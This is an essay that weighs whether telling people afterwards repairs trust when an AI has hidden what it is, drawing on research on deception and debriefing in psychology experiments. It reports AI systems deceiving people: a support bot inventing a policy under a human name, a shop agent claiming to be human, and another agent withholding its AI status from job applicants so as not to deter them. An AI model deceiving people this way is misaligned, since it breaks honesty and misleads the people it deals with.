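# Whether Telling People Afterwards Repairs Trust When an AI Has Concealed That It Is an AI

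## Concealment, debriefing and what would count as repair

People sometimes learn only afterwards that they have been dealing with an AI, as customers of the coding tool Cursor did in April 2025. Customers who were logged out when they switched between devices wrote to support and got an email from "Sam" saying that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that "Sam" was an AI bot and had made up the policy. The news spread among developers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then wrote on Reddit that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot". According to eWeek, the company afterwards began to label its AI-generated support replies.

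Truell's post is an example of late disclosure, in which an AI or its operator tells people during or after the interaction that they have been dealing with an AI. Whether late disclosure repairs trust is largely an older question about deception in general. Psychologists have unusual experience with this question because, since the 1960s, many of their experiments have depended on misleading participants and telling them the truth at the end. Experimental economists mostly refuse to deceive participants because they worry about how it affects them.

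News stories alone cannot settle whether telling people afterwards repairs trust. In the Cursor case, customers could object to a made-up policy, a signature that suggested a person, and an admission that came only after the complaints. Nobody knows how many would have cancelled if the same wrong answer had been signed "AI assistant".

### Ways of concealing

The most direct way to conceal an AI is with a false statement. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Claudius, an agent that ran a shop in the lunchroom of the AI company Anthropic, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

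An AI with a human persona can conceal what it is without ever claiming to be a person. "Sam" never wrote "I am a person", but customers reasonably read the name that way. In the spring of 2016, one of the teaching assistants on Georgia Tech's online course in artificial intelligence was a program named Jill Watson. Students learned this on the last day of class, according to Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson, Round Three* (2017). The persona can also belong to a real person. Miraflor's *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?* (2026) describes a woman who thought she was chatting with a friend on TikTok and found that an AI had been imitating the friend.

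An AI can also conceal what it is by staying silent when people assume it is human. Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco for the safety startup Andon Labs, interviewed job applicants by phone and did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. According to The Next Web, Luna said it left this out of the job listing because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

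Researchers disagree about whether this kind of silence counts as deception. In their review *Deception in Experiments*, Hertwig and Ortmann found agreement across earlier studies that intentional misstatement is deception, including lying about who the researcher or a fellow participant is. They also found wide agreement that merely withholding information, such as the hypothesis under test, need not be. Kimmel (2011), in *Deception in psychological research*, is stricter and counts purposefully withholding relevant information as passive deception.

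The unsettled cases involve what Hertwig and Ortmann call default assumptions. A participant who walks into a laboratory assumes that the experiment has not started until someone announces it, and researchers disagree about whether exploiting that assumption is deception. Luna did not tell applicants on the phone that it was an AI, which looks like the same sort of case. Applicants had no reason to ask whether the interviewer was human, because interviewers nearly always have been. As more people come to expect an AI on the line, the same silence will mislead fewer applicants.

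Hertwig and Ortmann suggest getting around the dispute by asking people, after a complete debriefing, whether they feel misled, and calling it deception if they do. They knew of nobody who had tried this. The test seems more useful for a question about trust, since a person's trust will depend more on their own view of what happened than on a research code. False statements, personas and silence therefore all count as concealment here, though some may well do more damage than others.

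### Trust, and in whom

Organizational researchers commonly define trust as the willingness to rely on another party who could let one down. It rests on judgments about that party's ability, goodwill and honesty, and late disclosure can raise one of these while lowering another. A student who learns that a good tutor was a program may think more highly of the program's ability and less highly of the university's honesty. Luna's explanation bears mostly on goodwill, because Luna was in effect admitting that some applicants would have preferred to know.

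It also matters whom the trust is in. The person may trust or distrust:

- the agent itself, such as the support bot or the tutor;
- its operator, the company or person who set it up;
- AI systems in general;
- strangers online, any of whom might now turn out to be a machine.

A Cursor customer has little reason to form an opinion of "Sam", whom they were never going to know for long, and the cancellations hurt the company. The woman on TikTok may have become suspicious, expecting to be deceived again by the same party or by others like it, and this could make her doubt the next message from any friend. A study whose only question is "how much do you trust this chatbot?" would not detect that suspicion.

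Georgia Tech's *Jill Watson's Terrific Twos* reports that students reacted overwhelmingly positively when they learned that their teaching assistant Jill was an AI. But this account comes from the institution that concealed the fact, and the students had chosen a course on artificial intelligence, so a clever example of it was likely to please them. Even taken at face value, the account is about how people felt about Jill. The university went on to use more AI teaching assistants, with names like Ian Braun and Stacy Sisko, and students could be enthusiastic about Jill and still wonder whether each later assistant was an AI.

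### What a debriefing is supposed to do

Debriefing means telling research participants, after a study, what the researchers really did and why. Psychologists divide it into dehoaxing and desensitizing. Dehoaxing corrects the false belief that the deception created, for example by telling participants that the electric shocks were fake or that the other player was a computer. Desensitizing deals with what the experience did to the participant, which may be distress or an unwelcome discovery about themselves. Someone who confided in a chatbot, believing it was a lonely stranger, might need both. Telling them "that was an AI" only dehoaxes, and it could easily make their embarrassment worse. Mills (1976) warned in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception* that a debriefing can do harm unless the experimenter conducts it with great care.

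Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, cites a longer list of purposes. It adds justifying the deception, so that investigators answer to the people they misled, and giving those people a chance to withdraw their data. According to the teaching notes in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, in a thorough debriefing the investigator reveals whatever was hidden, explains why the deception was necessary and why it no longer is, takes questions, and leaves a contact address. *Principle H* adds that expressing regret helps. By this standard, Truell's post was a partial debriefing. It dehoaxed readers by telling them that the policy did not exist and that a bot had written the email, but it reached only those who happened to read Reddit.

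Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, which Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce, requires psychologists to explain any deception "as early as is feasible", preferably when the participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection. Participants can then withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 also requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of. It lets them delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons if they take measures to reduce the risk of harm. The APA is revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, lists a session on the current draft.

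The reasons for debriefing people quickly apply fairly directly to AI. Athabasca's notes describe a hypothetical participant who feels needlessly guilty for two weeks, believing they have hurt someone, before learning that the victim was fictional. In another of Athabasca's teaching cases, researchers test how children respond to a friendly stranger and explain the ruse to the group later that day, but one child has already gone home anxious and feeling ill. Any late disclosure will similarly miss some people who have already left. The notes also give the usual reason for waiting, which is that early participants may tell later ones and spoil the experiment. An operator whose bot depends on passing for human has the same reason to wait, but no end of data collection would force it to disclose.

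### How far the laboratory carries over

Laboratory deception is a fair comparison because there, too, one party deliberately creates a false belief, the other acts on it, and the first then reveals the truth. Researchers can randomly assign participants to be misled or not, which a company with a support bot rarely does, and measure what participants think afterwards. Some of these experiments misled people about whether their partner was a person or a computer.

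Many studies have used deception. Hertwig and Ortmann report that 73 per cent of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* involved deception in 1978. The share fell to about 30 per cent by 1989 and then settled at between a third and two-fifths. They also coded all 117 studies that the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* published in 2002 and found deception in 63. In leading consumer research journals, by contrast, Kimmel's figures show that the share of studies using deception rose from 43 per cent to 80 per cent between 1975 and 2007.

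Still, a laboratory differs from a shop or a messaging app in ways that probably matter.

An ethics board has to approve an experiment before it begins, and the APA code prohibits deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Kimmel complains that boards are inconsistent, with one rejecting a plan that another approves unchanged. Even so, most bots get less scrutiny than this before they write to customers under a human name.

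Participants also agree to be in a study, though not to be deceived. Um argues that they hardly could agree to the deception, since knowing about it in advance would usually defeat it. But they know that they are in an experiment and that the experimenter has purposes of their own, whereas Luna's applicants thought they were in a job interview. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a study in which people don't know they are participants, and Hertwig and Ortmann found that social psychologists had almost entirely stopped running such studies by 2002. So recent experiments provide relatively little evidence about the kind of deception that most resembles a concealed AI.

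The purpose of the concealment also differs. An experimenter can say afterwards that the question was worth asking and could not be studied without deception, and the APA code requires both to be true. A participant may find this a decent reason. An operator who says "We thought you would hang up" gives a worse reason, and a fuller explanation might do the operator more harm than a brief one.

Finally, the debriefing comes from an institution that most participants already trust. People who have just learned that they were deceived have to decide whether to believe the new account, and a university's reputation helps. A company that hid its bot can offer mainly its own assurance that it is now telling the truth, and its customers may wonder what else it has left out.

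All four differences should make trust easier to restore in the laboratory. If debriefing fails there, I see little reason to expect a company's late disclosure to do better, while success in the laboratory is weaker evidence about companies. I would not make this a strict rule, because a few experiments did things to people that no support bot does, such as Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with their sham electric shocks, and a customer who got a correct refund from a machine has not lost much.

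### Splitting the loss of trust

Suppose researchers assign people at random to three groups, and everyone has the same conversation with the same AI. People in one group believe that their partner is human, and they rate their trust while they still believe it. Call the average rating H. Another group learns at the start that the partner is an AI, and its average after the conversation is U. The remaining group believes in a human partner throughout, learns the truth afterwards, and only then gives a rating, L. Then

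H − L = (H − U) + (U − L)

The left side is the total drop in trust between believing the partner is human and learning late that it is an AI. H − U is the AI penalty, the trust lost because people know the partner is an AI, even when they knew from the start. U − L is the deception penalty, the further trust lost because someone first concealed that the partner was an AI.

Suppose, with invented ratings on a seven-point scale, that H is 5.5, U is 4.8 and L is 4.1. The total drop is 1.4 points, and the AI penalty (H − U) and the deception penalty (U − L) are each 0.7, though they are equal only because of the numbers chosen. The equation is true for any ratings, so it predicts nothing, and either penalty could be negative. The deception penalty would be negative if people who got to know the agent before learning it was an AI ended up trusting it more than people who had known all along,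 which is one way to interpret the cheerful reactions of the students at Georgia Tech.

The AI penalty can appear without any deception. 김 (2026), in *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다* ("Something that isn't a person phoned our company"), reports the complaint of a Korean recruiter who took a call about rescheduling an interview. The caller said immediately that it was an applicant's AI assistant. The recruiter was still flustered, and thought less of the applicant for not bothering to phone personally. Because the assistant identified itself at the start, this reaction can't be a deception penalty. The penalty also fell more on the applicant than on the assistant, so H, U and L need to be measured separately for each party whose trustworthiness is in question.

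Keeping the conversation the same is difficult in practice. People who know they are talking to a machine may ask it different things or give up sooner, which would make U and L differ for reasons unrelated to deception. Experimenters can avoid this by using a fixed script, but that makes the exchange less natural.

Trust is repaired when L rises to U. H, the level of trust before the truth came out, is the wrong target because it rests on a false belief. To return trust to H, a disclosure would have to remove people's reservations about AI as well as their grievance about the concealment, and even an operator who had been honest from the start would not have removed those reservations. In the invented example, an apology that raises L from 4.1 to 4.5 recovers 0.4 of the 0.7 points lost to concealment, or a little over half. Measured against H, the same apology recovers 0.4 of 1.4 points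 and looks like a failure. If L did rise all the way to H, it would be worth checking that people had taken in the disclosure.

Whether late disclosure "works" depends on the alternative. In the example, it leaves trust 0.7 points lower than honesty at the start would, and 1.4 points lower than if the person never found out. The third alternative is exposure, where the person or a third party discovers the concealment before the deceiver admits it. If exposure would leave trust at 3.5, another invented figure, late disclosure leaves it 0.6 points higher.

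These comparisons apply to different decisions. Someone designing an agent can still choose honesty at the start, so U is the relevant alternative. An operator that has already concealed its AI can only confess or keep quiet. Keeping quiet leaves average trust at 5.5 if the AI is never exposed and 3.5 if it is. On these numbers, an operator that cared only about average trust would keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above 70 per cent, the point at which silence and confession both average 4.1. But people would withdraw some of the trust behind the 5.5 if they knew the facts, so a high score doesn't show that they are well served.

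Writers on deception have taken three main views of what telling people afterwards can do. The first is that a good debriefing undoes the harm. *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, a survey of 464 undergraduates, supports this view, since students from deception experiments rated their experience more positively than other participants did. The second is that disclosure itself makes people distrustful, a worry that the psychologist Herbert Kelman raised in 1967 and that Hertwig and Ortmann have since pressed. The third, which Um defends, is that telling people afterwards comes too late, because nobody can consent to or refuse a deception that has already happened.

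## The view that a good debriefing undoes the harm

Psychologists who defend deception in research often point out how much deception people accept in ordinary life. Kimmel compares most research deception to white lies. An experimenter says that a study is about learning when it is about memory, and nobody is worse off. On this view, people forgive a deception if there was a good reason for it, the deceiver explains it respectfully, and it did them no lasting damage. A debriefing can explain the reason respectfully and limit the damage, for instance by telling a participant that the experimenter made up the poor test score that upset them.

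A good debriefing could plausibly restore trust. A participant who finds out by accident that the other player was a computer knows only that the researcher lied, and has to guess what else was false. If the researcher tells them and explains why the experiment needed the lie, they have some reason to think the lie served one purpose and is now over. The researcher has also disclosed something they could have hidden, which is at least some evidence of honesty.

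The optimists do not claim that debriefing undoes the harm of every deception. Kimmel wants researchers to deceive only as a last resort, and *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* notes that other opponents of a ban consistently agree. Kimmel describes a study from the 1960s in which alcoholic volunteers thought they were trying out a treatment. The researchers injected them with a drug that briefly paralysed their breathing, and many believed they were dying. A defender of debriefing can accept that no explanation could undo that harm.

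### Milgram's participants

The best-known evidence comes from a harsh deception. At Yale in the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram recruited volunteers for what he said was a study of punishment and memory. Each volunteer had to give a "learner" electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake and the learner was working for Milgram, who wanted to see how far people would go before they refused. Milgram (1981) reported that 26 of 40 volunteers gave the highest shock. Many found it very hard, and *Behavioral study of obedience* describes sweating, trembling, stuttering, and nervous laughter that some people could not control.

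The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in 1964 that it was unethical to put people through the stress and humiliation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, Milgram replied that his results had upset people more than his methods, and asked who would have objected if every volunteer had stopped at "slight shock".

Milgram could also point to his follow-up survey. According to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, he told participants the truth straight after the session and assured the obedient ones that their behaviour was normal. A few weeks later he sent them a write-up of the results and the reasons for the study. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent said they were very glad to have taken part, 40 per cent were glad, and only 1.3 per cent were sorry or very sorry. Those who had obeyed and those who had refused gave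 similar answers. The Dish's *A Slightly Less Horrible Humanity* adds that 64 per cent said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over.

If people can be glad to have taken part in Milgram's experiment, they ought to find an hour with an undeclared chatbot easy to forgive. But the survey is weaker evidence for debriefing than it looks, because many participants apparently were not debriefed on the day. Pacific Standard's *Electric Schlock* reports that the writer Gina Perry found in the Yale archives that three-quarters of the participants left the laboratory without any debriefing. Milgram used the sessions he did hold mainly to calm people down, and Perry argues that he did not tell them then that the shocks were fake. In the terms used here, he did some desensitizing and very little dehoaxing. According to the blog The Memory Hole, one participant, Bill Menold, got official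 confirmation of the hoax months later in a form letter.

Perry's finding partly supports the optimists. If most participants learned the truth by post, and more than four in five were still glad, even slow disclosure did not turn them against the experiment. But in that case, a good conversation at the end of the session can't have made them glad. No one can say how much the letter contributed either, because the survey did not compare them with people who never learned the truth.

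Participants may have been glad for another reason. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, in *'Happy to have been of service'*, re-examined the participants' reactions in the Yale archive and argued that their happiness needs more explanation than their lack of distress. They explain it as "engaged followership", which Jarrett (2017) describes as a willingness to do bad things that seem right because they serve a grander cause, in this case science. One participant hoped that "my efforts, and cooperation have been somewhat useful".

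According to this explanation, participants forgave Milgram largely because they approved of his aims, so a letter explaining them would have helped. But Menold did not think science was a good enough reason, saying, "I think it's immoral to use people."

### The student survey

Smith and Richardson's 1983 survey, *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, covered more ordinary experiments. Undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments during the same academic quarter answered questions about harm and benefit, the adequacy of the debriefing, and how the experimenters had behaved. Deceived students gave higher ratings, but the more direct evidence on repair comes from students who felt that an experiment had harmed them. For these students, effective debriefing seemed to eliminate the negative effects.

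Rubin criticized the study in 1985. *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin* (1985) says that Rubin had mostly misunderstood the study's purpose. Smith and Richardson had asked students for their overall impressions of all the research they had taken part in, and had not tried to measure the effect of any particular manipulation. That may be a fair answer to Rubin, but a survey of overall impressions is less useful for judging a specific deception. A student who enjoyed four experiments and felt foolish after a fifth could still give a good overall rating.

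The comparison between deceived students and the rest also has a problem, because the two groups had been in different experiments. Kimmel remarks that research without deception often involves long, monotonous tasks. Students may have enjoyed the deception experiments in spite of the deception, because a staged emergency is more interesting than an hour of rating word lists. A study of AI would have the same problem if it compared a lively chat with an AI that hid what it was to a dull chat with one labelled as an AI.

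The finding about debriefing is more relevant, but it is hard to tell cause from effect. The students themselves judged the debriefing's quality, and someone who got over a bad experience quickly might well remember the debriefing as good. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning upset participants to a careful or a perfunctory debriefing.

### False information and bad conduct

In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013) separately examined how false instructions about the task, false feedback, and unprofessional conduct by the experimenter affected participants' mood and their trust in psychological researchers. False instructions and false feedback harmed neither, but unprofessional conduct was harmful. They conclude that ethics boards should reconsider how risky they take deception to be, and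 that researchers need better training and oversight.

This is probably the best evidence for the optimists, because it concerns trust and not just enjoyment. It suggests that people care more about how an experimenter treats them than about whether everything they hear is true. By the same reasoning, a patient support bot with a false name might damage trust in a company less than an honestly labelled one that keeps redirecting customers without helping them.

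It is less clear that lying to people about who they are talking to is the same kind of deception as giving them false instructions. A participant who misunderstands the point of a task has usually revealed little as a result. Someone who told a chatbot about their divorce, thinking it was a person, may feel that they spoke only because they believed this. Boynton and colleagues' result gives little guidance on such cases.

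Considerate treatment also has to begin well before the debriefing. Kimmel's example is Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of the obedience study. Burger screened out vulnerable people, told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their payment, and stopped the procedure soon after the 150-volt decision. A clinical psychologist ran the sessions, with instructions to end them at any sign of distress. Participants learned immediately that the learner had received no shocks. A company that conceals its AI carelessly and then apologizes well has copied the debriefing but not the earlier precautions.

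### What Christensen and Kimmel concluded

Two reviews of the wider literature support the optimists' view. Larry Christensen concluded in 1988, in a passage that Hertwig and Ortmann quote, that research participants do not think deception has harmed them and "do not seem to mind being misled". Ten years later Kimmel wrote that most of the evidence supported the same conclusion, and that deceived participants do not become resentful. He added that suspicion has a negligible effect on how people behave in experiments.

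Hertwig and Ortmann trace Kimmel's conclusion about resentment to five kinds of finding. Participants in deception experiments seldom regret taking part. They consider the experiments scientifically useful and will accept deception for the sake of research. They also report more enjoyment, less boredom and more educational benefit than participants in other experiments. Students are less critical of deception than psychologists, faculty and members of ethics committees. Finally, a 1992 questionnaire study by Sharpe, Adair and Roese found that the continued use of deception had not made the participant population more negative about psychological research.

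The gap between students and committees suggests that professionals may be indignant on behalf of people who are not. Regulators could make the same mistake about customers deceived by bots. But some of the students were judging proposed experiments, and it is easier to approve of a deception on paper than to accept one after falling for it. Hertwig and Ortmann, who also collected studies that point the other way, think it is still an open question whether participants resent being deceived.

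### Forgiving a deception and believing the deceiver

Nearly all this evidence is people's own accounts of their experience, often given to the institution that deceived them. A student taking part for course credit may see no point in complaining. Someone who has been through an unpleasant hour also has a motive to decide it was worthwhile, especially after a professor has explained the study's importance.

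The people answering are also a selected group. Milgram's participants had volunteered for an experiment at Yale, and even students who take part as a course requirement may half expect a psychologist to trick them.

A more basic problem is that people can forgive a deception without believing the deceiver's next statement. We may not resent a friend's practical jokes, but we still watch for the next one. In 1977 Christensen himself concluded from two experiments that people who had knowingly taken part in a manipulative study would try to resist manipulation in later ones. Hertwig and Ortmann point out that his 1988 review left this work out. They also suggest that the students who do not resent deception may be the ones who expect it. Their lack of resentment would look like a success in a survey, even though they had never trusted the experimenter much.

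A more recent paper, *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, reports two large studies that used coin-flip and die-roll tasks to measure participants' honesty. Participants whom researchers had deceived in the past behaved no differently in these tasks from other participants, although they tended to be more attentive and more suspicious. The unchanged behaviour is somewhat reassuring, but a person can report a coin flip truthfully while doubting everything the experimenter says.

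A better test would require participants to risk money on the experimenter's word. After the debriefing, the experimenter could offer them a choice between a small payment now and the promise of a larger one next week. If debriefed participants chose the promise as often as people who had never been deceived, that would be much better evidence of repaired trust than a questionnaire about whether they were glad to have come.

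### What the view predicts for an AI

In the three-group comparison, the optimists predict that prompt and considerate disclosure will bring L close to U, nearly eliminating the deception penalty. People may still prefer a human, and the optimists don't claim that disclosure will reduce this AI penalty.

Suppose a support bot called "Anna" sorts out a billing problem. A minute later the company tells the customer that Anna is an AI and explains that it was testing whether customers could get equally good help without knowing what they were talking to. It apologizes for the false name and offers to have a person check the answer. The optimists should expect the company to lose hardly more trust than if it had labeled Anna as an AI from the start. If Anna got the bill wrong, they would expect the company to have to correct that too, since the explanation would not return the customer's money.

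Trust will probably recover less if the company concealed the AI because customers hang up on bots, however well it words its message. If Boynton and colleagues' finding carries over, a curt or evasive admission could do more harm than the false name did. These are extrapolations from studies with human experimenters, and customers may not believe that an AI can regret anything. If they don't, an apology from Anna, the AI, would achieve less than the same apology from a named person at the company.

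The prediction would be wrong if customers who received this kind of message still trusted the company clearly less than customers who had known from the start. It would also be wrong if both groups gave equally good ratings afterwards but the misled customers were more likely to double-check the company's next answer.

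## The view that disclosure itself teaches distrust

Telling a customer "we misled you, and here is why" also teaches them that people in this position sometimes mislead. Even if the reason is good and the apology sincere, the customer will be more wary of whoever they deal with next. A customer who double-checks the company's next answer has learned to do so from the disclosure.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman thought that research participants were learning to distrust experimenters. *Human use of human subjects* (Kelman, 1967) describes how psychologists deceive people to get natural behaviour, the people find out, and they arrive at the next experiment suspicious. As a result, "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes". Participants might not know what an experiment was about, but they would know that it "is not what the experimenter says it is".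 Kelman objected to how routinely psychologists used deception, but he did not call for a ban. He thought they probably could not study many important problems without it.

Kelman (1982) later extended the worry beyond the laboratory in *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods*. He argued that government, business and the media had already made people cynical, and that social scientists who deceive lend their authority to that cynicism. His example was research on helping, in which actors feign injury to see whether bystanders step in. The more common such studies become, the easier it is to walk past an injured stranger, thinking it is "probably just another experiment".

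Distrustful participants can also retaliate. In *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research*, Kelman (1972) noted that they can give false information or do a task badly on purpose, though they seldom do so while they accept the investigator as legitimate.

### Why economists ban deception

Experimental economists turned this worry into a rule against deceiving participants. They usually pay participants according to their choices, and the choices are informative only if participants believe what they are told about the payments and the other players. Someone who suspects that the other player is a computer may play differently. Davis and Holt give this as the reason for keeping a reputation for honesty among students, in a standard textbook that Hertwig and Ortmann quote. They add that students who discover a deception may tell their friends.

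In *The Costs of Deception*, Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) describe an experiment as a game in which the experimenter chooses whether to be honest and the participant chooses whether to trust. If the two meet only once, the experimenter may gain by deceiving, so a calculating participant should be doubtful from the start. In practice, people often trust a stranger at first. Dickhaut, Hubbard and McCabe saw this in a two-round trust game, but players whose trust was abused in the first round typically made sure it did not happen again.

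Economists want to protect that initial trust, which they treat as a common good that every experimenter uses and a few can spoil. A researcher who deceives participants gets a more convenient design or a quicker publication, but much of the harm falls on whoever next recruits the same students, including researchers who have never misled anyone. Economists therefore argue that researchers will decide badly if they judge for themselves whether a study justifies deception, and that a flat ban takes the decision away from them. Experimental economists seem to follow the ban. In one survey, they estimated that they used deception in fewer than one in fifty of their experiments.

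*To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) tested whether participants' trust in experimenters is a shared resource that deception depletes. Economists deceived some participants, and the results gave qualified support to the ban on deception in economics experiments.

### Resentment and suspicion

Hertwig and Ortmann searched the psychological literature for evidence of these costs. They contrasted several unfavourable findings on resentment with the favourable ones Kimmel had collected. In a 1983 study by Allen, only the deceived participants called the experiment worthless and said they would not recommend it to a friend. In Finney's 1987 experiment, deceived participants were more depressed, hostile and anxious than others, yet they did not avoid later research. In bargaining games, players sometimes give up money to punish someone who has lied to them.

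Kelman's concern was closer to suspicion than to resentment. Hertwig and Ortmann found fourteen studies of conformity that compared suspicious participants with unsuspicious ones. Many conformity experiments follow a design by Solomon Asch, in which a participant judges the length of lines alongside other "participants" who work for the experimenter and give wrong answers. The experimenter counts how often the real participant agrees with them, and afterwards asks whether anything seemed deceptive.

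In ten of the fourteen studies, suspicious participants conformed less than unsuspicious ones. The difference was not statistically significant in the other four, and suspicious participants did not conform more in any study. In one 1966 study, the average conformity score was 26 per cent for unsuspicious participants and 12 per cent for suspicious ones.

Hertwig and Ortmann could calculate effect sizes for nine of the ten studies, on a scale from 0 to 1 where psychologists conventionally call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Several effects were about 0.3, the lowest was 0.21, and the highest was nearly 0.9. Squaring the effect size gives the share of the variation in conformity that is associated with suspicion, so 0.3 means about 9 per cent.

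These comparisons cannot establish that suspicion made people independent. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a whole group has more reason to become suspicious of the group, and may like to say afterwards that they recognised the deception. Participants also hide what they know. In two experiments by Newberry, a confederate gave participants inside information, and between 30 and 80 per cent of them, depending on the condition, later denied having it. If suspicious people are counted as unsuspicious, the measured difference will be too small.

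### Warnings and past experience

Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the suspicion themselves. Hertwig and Ortmann found eight studies of this kind. Specific warnings, such as a confederate telling participants the experiment's true purpose, generally changed behaviour. Vague warnings, such as a remark that a few experiments have to deceive people, mostly did not.

Finney tested both kinds in a conformity experiment. Participants who were told nothing about deception conformed 1.9 times on average, and those told that they "may be deceived" conformed 2.3 times, which was not a significant difference. Those told that they "will be deceived" conformed 4.1 times. The definite warning greatly increased conformity, whereas suspicious participants in the fourteen studies conformed less or about the same, so it is hard to predict what a distrustful person will do. Perhaps some people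 who are sure of a trick decide to play along.

Finney also suggested that warning participants they "may be deceived" had little effect because they already believed it. If so, the weak results for vague warnings are less reassuring than they seem, because the comparison group was already somewhat suspicious.

The nine studies that followed people from one experiment to another most closely resemble late disclosure. In 1966, Brock and Becker gave participants a complete debriefing, a partial one or none, and then measured how readily they complied in a second experiment. Half of those with a partial debriefing or none complied, compared with only 10 per cent of the fully debriefed. This difference appeared only when the second experiment had something obviously in common with the first. The study is about the best support in the review for the view that disclosure teaches distrust, because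 the most complete disclosure produced the most resistance.

Other studies found smaller or different effects. In *Demand characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived*, Calder describes an experiment in which some undergraduates took part in one attitude-change study and others in five. The number of studies affected their general attitudes towards experiments but not how they performed. Debriefing apparently helped participants in a study of false intelligence-test scores. Those who learned that their scores were made up improved more on a similar test a week later than those who never learned it.

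### First-hand and second-hand experience

Hertwig and Ortmann distinguish between people who have been deceived and debriefed and people who have only heard that researchers deceive, from a lecture, a friend or the news. Economists tend to assume that hearing about deception is enough to cause distrust. If so, one laboratory can make a whole campus distrust researchers; otherwise, the damage is mostly limited to the people it deceived.

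First-hand experience seems to matter more. Christensen's 1977 experiments used verbal conditioning, in which an experimenter tries to shape what a person says by rewarding certain words. It failed with participants who had already been through a manipulative experiment and its debriefing, but still worked with those who had only heard that experiments may manipulate people. Krupat and Garonzik later asked 255 psychology students what they would expect if they took part in a study. Being deceived once was enough to make students expect more deception, while the number of psychology courses they had taken made no significant difference.

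Two older studies suggest the opposite. Rubin and Moore found that suspicion was associated with the number of psychology courses participants had taken, not the number of deception experiments they remembered. Higbee found that students rated psychologists as less truthful at the end of a semester than at the beginning. Ortmann and Hertwig found no clear evidence that second-hand experience changes behaviour, but added that this is difficult to study because researchers would need comparable students who have not heard about deception.

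MacCoun and Kerr (1987) observed second-hand suspicion by accident, when one of the six jurors in their mock jury had a real epileptic seizure. Darley and Latané had faked a seizure in a famous experiment to see who would help. Three of the five other jurors told the experimenters they had wondered whether this one was genuine, and two looked for hidden observers even while helping. The only juror who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. The most suspicious juror had started studying psychology in high school, and another remembered reading about Milgram.

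The incident shows how disclosing a deception could harm someone who had no part in it. Researchers fake a seizure and publish the result, lecturers teach it, and students learn that a seizure in a psychology laboratory may be an act. When someone then has a real seizure, the students hesitate. If MacCoun and Kerr had been studying helping, they would also have recorded the hesitation as ordinary bystander apathy.

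Still, this was one event with five witnesses, and people hesitate in emergencies for many reasons. The jurors were also in a psychology laboratory, where suspicion was reasonable, and they might have acted faster on a street. The seizure closely resembled one that students read about, so what the jurors had learned may have worked more like a specific tip-off than a vague warning. That would explain why second-hand knowledge seemed to matter so much here and so little in some of the other studies.

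### The defenders' replies

Defenders of deception can point out that these effects depend heavily on the task. In one pair of experiments, earlier deception changed how much people learned incidentally but not their attitudes. Some suspicious participants also still follow the instructions. Hertwig and Ortmann accept this and claim only that the effects can be substantial.

Most of the studies also date from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, when deceptions were often harsher. Hertwig and Ortmann answer that the defenders rely on the same old studies, and that newer work on expectations supports their own view. They cite Krupat and Garonzik, and Epley and Huff, whose participants expected to be more suspicious in future if their debriefing revealed the deception.

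A stronger challenge came in 2019 from a study by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch, summarized in the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*. They recruited more than 600 people from psychology, economics and online participant pools to play games that included dividing money with another player. They deceived nobody, but asked participants about their suspicion and their past experience of deception. People who had been deceived before were no more suspicious than others, and suspicious people played much as trusting people did. A follow-up analysis found that suspicion was over 30 times more likely to have had no effect than to have had one. This agrees with the coin-flip and die-roll studies described earlier.

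This is good evidence that suspicion has little effect in games of this kind, but weaker evidence about the effect of past deception. Krasnow and colleagues could not choose which participants had been deceived before, and people put off by an earlier experiment might not have signed up. The task may also explain why their results differ from those of the conformity studies. Participants who realize that the group is acting no longer feel much pressure to agree with it, while players dividing money may follow a settled idea of what is fair whether or not they are suspicious.

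Kelman's prediction did not come true, since psychologists still run experiments and many still involve deception. Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that psychologists avoided the problem by constantly replacing their participants. In a 1989 survey of 242 American psychology departments, 93 per cent recruited from introductory courses, where few students have had time to be deceived. Studies in two leading journals had relied on such students much less in the late 1960s. The explanation is speculative, because first-year students are also cheap and easy to recruit. But if it is right, trust held up partly because researchers stopped using people who had already been debriefed. Companies could not preserve trust this way, because they cannot replace their customers every year and their competitors deal with the same public.

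Ortmann and Hertwig advised economists to keep their ban on deception. They have been less strict with psychologists, and according to Science News' *Lies, damned lies and psychology experiments*, Hertwig does not want to ban deceptive research.

### When suspicion is accurate

A person who becomes more suspicious after a debriefing may just be better informed. Deception is still common in social psychology, so a student is right to leave a debriefing expecting to be deceived in some later experiments. Both sides in this debate, however, tend to treat suspicion as damage and argue about how much of it there is.

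Suppose that 30 per cent of the support agents with human names in some industry are AIs, and that a customer thinks 2 per cent are. Then one of the agents admits to being an AI, and the customer's estimate rises to 25 per cent. The customer is now more suspicious, but the error has shrunk from 28 percentage points to 5. If the estimate had jumped to 80 per cent, the error would have grown to 50 points. A survey that recorded only a rise in suspicion would not show whether the disclosure had made the customer's estimate more or less accurate.

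Optimists can accept this because dehoaxing is meant to replace a false belief with a true one. Kelman's side can also accept it, because they object to the deception that makes the suspicion accurate.

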